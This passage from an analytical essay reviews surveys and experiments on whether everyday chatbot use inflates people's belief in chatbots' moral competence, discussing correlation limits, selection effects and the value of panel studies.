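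The donation study also shows why researchers can't infer people's trust in a chatbot from their behaviour. ChatGPT had mostly recommended what people were inclined to do, so their donations did not reflect how highly they rated it. A researcher who looked only at behaviour would have missed a large difference in stated trust. Researchers have to ask about perceived moral competence directly to learn whether use inflates it, and they have to measure reliance as well to learn whether the inflation matters.

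People may also rely on an AI first and come to believe in its moral competence as a result. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, ran two experiments in which 5,639 people could make a donation decision themselves or delegate it. They delegated more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was another human, and those who delegated felt less responsible, especially if they had delegated to an AI. When the donation was real, participants also adjusted their beliefs about the AI's capability in ways that helped justify delegating.

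Delegating a decision goes further than taking advice, but the same motive could affect the office worker. If she would rather not report her friend and the chatbot gives her a respectable reason not to, she has an incentive to think it judges these matters well. Her high opinion of its ethics would then come from wanting to be excused, and might have little to do with a year of using it for emails.

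## Surveys linking chatbot use to belief in its moral competence

The most direct evidence about people like the office worker would come from asking the same people how often they use chatbots for ordinary tasks and how well they think chatbots judge right and wrong. Several recent surveys come close, but in each, the researchers either left out one of these questions or did not report how the answers to the two relate.

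### Asking a chatbot what is right

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) examines whether religious people are more willing to take moral questions to a chatbot. The researchers surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September. Participants reported how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot, from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more), and how far they agreed that chatbots are "trusted authorities" on moral advice. The second question is a fairly direct measure of perceived moral competence.

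People who credited chatbots with more moral authority asked them for moral advice more often. The published coefficients imply correlations of about .49 in the first survey and .64 in the second, which are high for measures that each use a single question. Part of this association comes from other differences between people, such as how religious they are and how much moral advice they seek in general. After adjusting for these, participants one standard deviation higher on perceived authority were still 0.25 standard deviations higher on advice seeking in the first survey and 0.43 in the second.

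But "use" here means asking moral questions. The main analyses include no measure of how often participants used chatbots for anything else, and someone who asks a chatbot moral questions every day may never draft an email with it. The analyses therefore can't show whether a year of drafting emails with a chatbot affects belief in its moral competence.

Many of the people who ask chatbots for moral advice seem to ask many other sources too. Zheng and colleagues averaged how often participants took moral questions to 13 other sources, leaving out religious ones. This average predicted asking a chatbot much better than perceived authority did in the first survey (0.60 against 0.25) and about as well in the second (0.41 against 0.43). A person may therefore consult a chatbot often without thinking especially highly of it.

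Participants who prayed and attended services more often sought more moral advice from chatbots (r = .31 and .33). They also credited chatbots with more moral authority, although in the second survey this difference was no longer significant after adjustment for age, education, income, social status and politics. If religious people also use chatbots more for everyday tasks, a survey that didn't account for religion could find a correlation between everyday use and belief in chatbots' moral competence even if use had no effect on belief. If religious people use chatbots less for everyday tasks, the same survey could miss a real relationship between use and belief.

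The authority question is also a little ambiguous. "Trusted authorities" could mean that the respondent trusts chatbots or that people in general do, so someone who thinks the public trusts chatbots far too much could truthfully agree.

### High use and moderate trust in Malaysia

Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked about general chatbot use in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, a survey of 758 people in Malaysia, nearly all of them university students. About 76% used chatbots at least a few times a week, and 54% used them for personal advice. Yet respondents' average trust in chatbots was only 2.77 on a scale from 1 to 5, just below "moderately confident".

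The overall average of 2.77 can't show how trust varies with use, so the fairly low trust in this mostly experienced group isn't evidence against inflation. If the regular users averaged 3.01 and everyone else 2.00, the overall average would be 0.762 × 3.01 + 0.238 × 2.00, or 2.77. It would also be 2.77 if trust were lower among regular users, with an average of 2.53 against 3.54 for everyone else. The question also concerned trust in chatbots generally, rather than in their moral competence, and without a measure of how much trust chatbots deserve, even 2.77 could be too high.

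The students then imagined asking a chatbot about personal dilemmas, such as a conflict between their religion and a personal choice, or consent in a relationship. They rated the chatbot's perceived morality, meaning its ability to tell right from wrong and make moral judgements. They also rated five other qualities, and three of these directly predicted perceived morality:

| Perceived quality | Standardised coefficient |
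|---|---|
| Agency (acting on its own intentions, beyond its programming) | 0.28 |
| Likeability | 0.21 |
| Intelligence | 0.20 |

Seeming humanlike or lively predicted perceived morality only indirectly, through agency. All five qualities together accounted for 31% of the variation.

The results for likeability and intelligence suggest how a year of using a chatbot for emails could raise the office worker's belief in its moral competence, even if she doesn't misunderstand how it works. She finds the chatbot pleasant and clever because it has helped her, and this good impression spreads to her view of its ethics, which psychologists call a halo effect. The survey can't establish that this happens, though, because the students gave all the ratings in one sitting, and someone who is generally keen on chatbots may rate them highly on everything.

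Liew and colleagues collected the data needed to test whether chatbot use predicts perceived morality, but none of the models they report includes frequency of use. They gave everyone the same scenarios partly to reduce differences that came from prior experience, which made sense for their purpose but doesn't help answer this question. An analysis of their data could compare daily users with weekly users, but it would show little about people who hardly use chatbots, since only 52 of the 758 students used them once a month or less.

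After accounting for how agentic, clever and likeable students found chatbots, the researchers checked whether general trust in AI and religiosity improved their prediction of perceived morality. Neither made a significant difference, and together they raised the explained variation only from 30.6% to 30.9%. Surveys that measure only general trust, such as the one of Edinburgh students, are therefore a doubtful guide to belief in moral competence.

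### Does a mind make a good moral adviser?

Using chatbots might also increase belief in their moral competence by making people think they have minds. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) asked 300 US residents whether ChatGPT could be conscious and how often they used it. According to the University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, two-thirds thought it had some degree of consciousness, and more frequent users were more likely to think so.

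Consciousness is different from moral competence. A toddler is conscious but would give poor moral advice, while a program with no experiences could recommend the wise course if a good enough record of human advice had shaped its answers. Colombatto points out that consciousness goes with the ability to plan, act intentionally and control oneself, which ethics and law require for responsibility. Belief in consciousness is therefore relevant to moral agency, but not to the quality of the advice.

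People who attribute consciousness to a chatbot don't necessarily take its advice. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) had 410 Americans answer 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The choices actually came from earlier participants, who were right about 62% of the time. Participants also rated ChatGPT's consciousness and its capacity for 20 mental states, which fell into two groups, intelligence (such as reasoning and memory) and experience (such as happiness and fear).

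Participants rated ChatGPT at 59 out of 100 on average for intelligence and only 12 for experience. Those who credited it with more intelligence took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more experience did so somewhat less often. Belief in its consciousness correlated mostly with belief in its experience. It had a weak negative correlation with taking advice (r = −.10) but a positive one with how much people said they trusted ChatGPT in general (r = .25). As in the experiments with moral advice, people's stated trust did not match their behaviour.

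This study also weakens the evidence for a link between use and belief in consciousness. Colombatto and colleagues asked separately about three kinds of AI. The table shows how much consciousness ratings and advice-taking differed with each step up an eight-step scale of use, holding use of the other two kinds constant.

| More frequent use of | Consciousness attributed to ChatGPT, out of 100 | Changing one's answer to match ChatGPT's, in percentage points |
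|---|---|---|
| Chatbots such as ChatGPT | +0.3 (not significant) | +0.7 (not significant) |
| Social AI such as Replika, a companion app | +4.5 | −2.3 |
| Digital assistants such as Siri | 0.0 (not significant) | +3.0 |

Ordinary chatbot use, the kind closest to the office worker's, had no detectable relationship with either outcome. For advice-taking, though, the margin of error runs from −1.1 to +2.4 points per step. Advice-taking could therefore be anywhere from 8 points lower to 17 points higher among people who used a chatbot several times a day than among people who had never used one.

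The two surveys may not conflict. In the earlier one, many frequent ChatGPT users may also have talked to companion apps, and those people could have produced the correlation. Or the relationship may have weakened as chatbots became ordinary. Either way, the 2024 result does not establish that routine use makes people attribute minds to chatbots.

The later study also included a small experiment on exposure. It randomly assigned about half the participants to do the population task before rating ChatGPT's mind and the rest to do it afterwards. Seeing 40 of ChatGPT's supposed choices made no detectable difference to how intelligent participants rated it (60 against 58). Consciousness ratings were higher after the task (24 against 19), but the evidence for a real difference was weak. Each choice was only a country name, however, which is not much like a conversation. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone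 (2023), whom Colombatto and colleagues cite, found that as few as three answers from ChatGPT made people credit it with more mental capacities.

Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a capacity for emotion might count in an adviser's favour when the advice is about a relationship. The second survey by Zheng and colleagues allows a rough check of this idea because it measured how humanlike people found chatbots. People who found them more humanlike sought more moral advice from them, but this association almost disappeared (0.04) after adjustment for perceived moral authority and the other measures. Together with the indirect effect of humanlikeness in Malaysia, this suggests that seeing a chatbot as humanlike matters for moral trust mainly when people also believe it can judge or act for itself.

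These beliefs also depend on which machine people have in mind. In research that Liew and colleagues review, people credited ChatGPT with more agency than a voice assistant like Alexa but less than more autonomous systems. They credited all of these with little capacity for experience, though perhaps slightly more to Replika. A poll on whether "AI" can make moral judgements will therefore combine opinions about different machines. A daily ChatGPT user may be thinking of the chatbot, while someone who doesn't use it may be thinking of a self-driving car or a robot in a film.

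### Wonder instead of understanding

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, report a result that does not fit well with the suspicion about the office worker. They tested people's knowledge of AI with multiple-choice questions instead of self-ratings, and found that those who knew less were generally keener to use it. Few people expect this. When they asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers to target with AI products, all of them chose the more knowledgeable ones.

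Their explanation is that AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works. In one study, 1,000 people took a 17-question test and then rated AI on seven-point scales. The published coefficients imply the following differences between someone with ten right answers and someone with fifteen:

| Rating | The person with ten right answers, compared with the person with fifteen |
|---|---|
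| Interest in AI products and services | 0.2 points higher |
| AI seems magical | 0.65 points higher |
| AI inspires awe | 0.7 points higher |
| AI is capable of tasks such as writing a news article | 0.35 points lower |
| Fear of what AI will do to humanity | 0.45 points higher |

So the less knowledgeable people were slightly more interested in AI even though they thought it less capable and feared it more. In a follow-up to another study, they also considered it less ethical to have AI carry out various tasks. (That is a judgement about whether people *should* use AI for a task, which is different from how well AI can judge right and wrong.)

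In this chain, people overrate what chatbots can do because they overrate their own understanding of them. People who find AI magical presumably don't feel that they understand it, and these participants didn't rate its abilities higher than people who knew more did. If the same holds for ethics, someone might take moral questions to a chatbot out of wonder, without feeling that they understand it or thinking especially highly of its competence. Surveys that count how often people ask for moral advice could therefore be measuring wonder rather than belief in a chatbot's moral competence.

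In their last study, Tully and colleagues gave about half of 1,006 people tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, and gave the rest tasks such as checking an article's facts. People who knew less about AI were keener than others to have it do the first kind of task and less keen to have it do the second. Advising someone about a friend's dishonesty resembles writing an editorial more than checking facts, so the first result seems likely to extend to moral advice. This is an inference, because none of the results concern moral advice specifically.

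However, the findings don't refute the chain. Tully and colleagues measured what people knew rather than what they felt they knew, and the two were almost unrelated among the Louisville engineering students. Some people with low scores may be quite sure that they understand chatbots. The researchers also didn't change anyone's knowledge, so some other difference between more and less knowledgeable people could explain both the sense of magic and the interest in AI.

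In one study by Tully and colleagues, of 401 people recruited online, those who scored lower on the knowledge test tended to have used AI tools more often in the previous six months (a correlation of about −.28). If using AI taught people how it works, the correlation should have been positive. Frequent chatbot users at the University of Utah and in the study by Rismanchian and colleagues, however, knew somewhat more. The difference may come from what counted as use. Tully and colleagues combined writing assistants such as ChatGPT with image generators, design services and health apps, and using a meditation app that runs on AI probably teaches a person little about how AI works.

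### How often people use it, or what they do with the answers

Kurmanbayeva, Tanabayeva and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Pseudo-Confidence Paradox* that what people do with an answer matters more than how many answers they get, so frequency of use may be the wrong thing to measure. They surveyed 216 adults in Kazakhstan, about 90% of whom used AI. On one question, about 60% of respondents correctly recognised that a confident, detailed answer is not necessarily reliable.

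Frequency of use had no statistically significant relationship with getting it right. People who used AI three to five times a week did best (74%), and daily users did worse (57%). The way people handled answers did have a significant relationship with it:

| What respondents do with AI answers | Got the question right |
|---|---|
| Compare them with other sources | 67.8% |
| Edit them slightly and use them | 64.9% |
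| Check them in practice | 61.3% |
| Use them as they are | 28.6% |
| Rarely use AI because they distrust it | 12.5% |

Kurmanbayeva and colleagues take this as support for checking AI answers. But people who made only slight edits to the answers did about as well as those who checked them. The significant result comes mostly from the low scores in the last two rows. The last row is especially strange, because people who avoid AI out of distrust should be especially likely to say that a confident answer can be wrong. Perhaps they misread the question or chose a "don't know" option, but it is impossible to tell from only one question.

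The sample also consisted of volunteers, and the article's ethics statement describes the work as purely conceptual, with no human participants, which is hard to reconcile with 216 questionnaires. At most, the survey gives a reason to ask about habits as well as frequency. Two people who use a chatbot every day may learn very different things from it if only one of them checks the references.

None of the survey's questions concerned moral trust, and its remedy transfers only partly, because moral advice is harder to check than a fact.

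### Why the links cannot simply be joined

A correlation for each link doesn't establish the whole chain, as the example with two correlations of 0.5 showed. If the links are weaker, the correlation between chatbot use and trust in chatbots' moral judgement could fall within an even wider range. This would be the case if one survey found that use correlates 0.3 with felt understanding, and another found that felt understanding correlates 0.3 with trust.

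Call the two known correlations *a* and *b*. The third correlation can lie anywhere between

*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) and *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

With *a* = *b* = .3, the product *ab* is .09 and the square root is .91, so the correlation between use and moral trust can be anything from −.82 to 1.

The reason is easier to see if each measure is drawn as an arrow, with the correlation between two measures equal to the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Arrows that point the same way have a correlation of 1, and arrows at right angles have a correlation of 0. A correlation of .3 corresponds to about 73 degrees. If the arrows for use and moral trust are both 73 degrees from the arrow for felt understanding and on the same side of it, they can coincide, which gives a correlation of 1. If they are on opposite sides, they are about 145 degrees apart, which gives a correlation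 of −.82.

Use and moral trust could be negatively correlated even if felt understanding is positively correlated with both. Some people may feel they understand chatbots because they use them every day, and others because they have read enthusiastic articles about them. The daily users might have seen many mistakes and distrust the moral advice, while the readers might rarely use a chatbot but think it wise. Felt understanding would then correlate with moral trust across the whole group if the readers' trust were high enough, and with use if daily users felt they understood chatbots better than most people do.

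The two known correlations guarantee a positive correlation between use and moral trust only if their squares add up to more than 1. If the two are equal, each has to exceed about .71. Survey measures of such different things rarely correlate that strongly. Even with the correlation of .53 between use and self-rated AI literacy among the Utah students, the correlation between literacy and moral trust would have to be above .84.

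If felt understanding were the only connection between use and moral trust, the correlation between them would be .09, the product of use's correlation with felt understanding and felt understanding's correlation with moral trust. Use would then account for less than 1% of the variation in moral trust, and a researcher would need roughly 970 people for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. Both surveys by Zheng and colleagues and the Malaysian survey were smaller, so they could easily miss it even if the chain were exactly right. A strong correlation in one of them would suggest that something else connects use and trust as well.

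### Belief first or use first

A survey large enough to find a correlation between chatbot use and moral trust would still not show which came first. Zheng and colleagues reasonably assumed that people consult advisers they respect, so their statistical model runs from perceived authority to advice seeking. But people may also come to respect an adviser they have consulted, as Hüholt's experiments on delegating donations to an AI suggest. Zheng's data can't distinguish between the two, because the model has enough connections to reproduce the observed correlations exactly and would fit just as well with that direction reversed.

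People also choose whether to keep using a chatbot, and this alone can produce a correlation between use and belief in its moral competence. Suppose 100 people try a chatbot for the first time. Half rate its moral competence at 4 out of 7, half rate it at 2, and none of them change their minds. A year later, 80% of those who rated it 4 and 40% of those who rated it 2 still use it regularly.

| A year later | People who rate it 4 | People who rate it 2 | Average rating |
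|---|---|---|---|
| Regular users | 40 | 20 | 3.3 |
| Everyone else | 10 | 30 | 2.5 |

A survey at this point would find that regular users rate the chatbot's moral competence 0.8 points higher, even though using it changed nobody's belief. A national poll of 10,000 people that split its answers by use would estimate this difference more precisely, but it still wouldn't show what caused it.

Panel data, which researchers collect by asking the same people the same questions several times, would help. In the example, a panel would show that nobody's rating had changed. In a real panel, researchers could take people who gave the same moral rating in January and see whether the heavier chatbot users gave higher ratings by July. They could also take people who used chatbots equally often in January and see whether those who gave higher ratings were using them more by July. If both were true, chatbot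 use and moral ratings would each increase the other, and researchers could compare the two effects to see which was larger.

In the survey of July 2023, the average consciousness rating for ChatGPT was 25.6 out of 100, and 33% of respondents gave it the lowest possible rating. By the summer of 2024, the average was 21.5 and 43% gave the lowest rating. Colombatto and colleagues think this change is more likely to reflect differences between the two samples than growing scepticism as people got used to chatbots, partly because other evidence links use with attributing more consciousness. Surveying the same people both times would have let them check whether individuals changed their minds.

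Two survey rounds would still leave some doubt, because a person who is enthusiastic about technology may use chatbots more and also become more impressed with them each year, whether or not her own use has any effect. With three or more rounds, researchers can compare each person with herself. They can check whether the office worker, after months of using the chatbot more than she usually does, rates its moral competence higher than usual in the next round. This removes the influence of anything about her that stays the same, such as her religion or general optimism.

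A panel survey doesn't remove the influence of outside events. If a participant's employer switches to a better model between rounds, she may use it more and think more highly of its advice, and the higher opinion may be deserved. Researchers would have to record which model each person was using and test that model's moral judgement in every round. Otherwise they could find that belief rose with use without knowing whether it rose more than the model's judgement justified.
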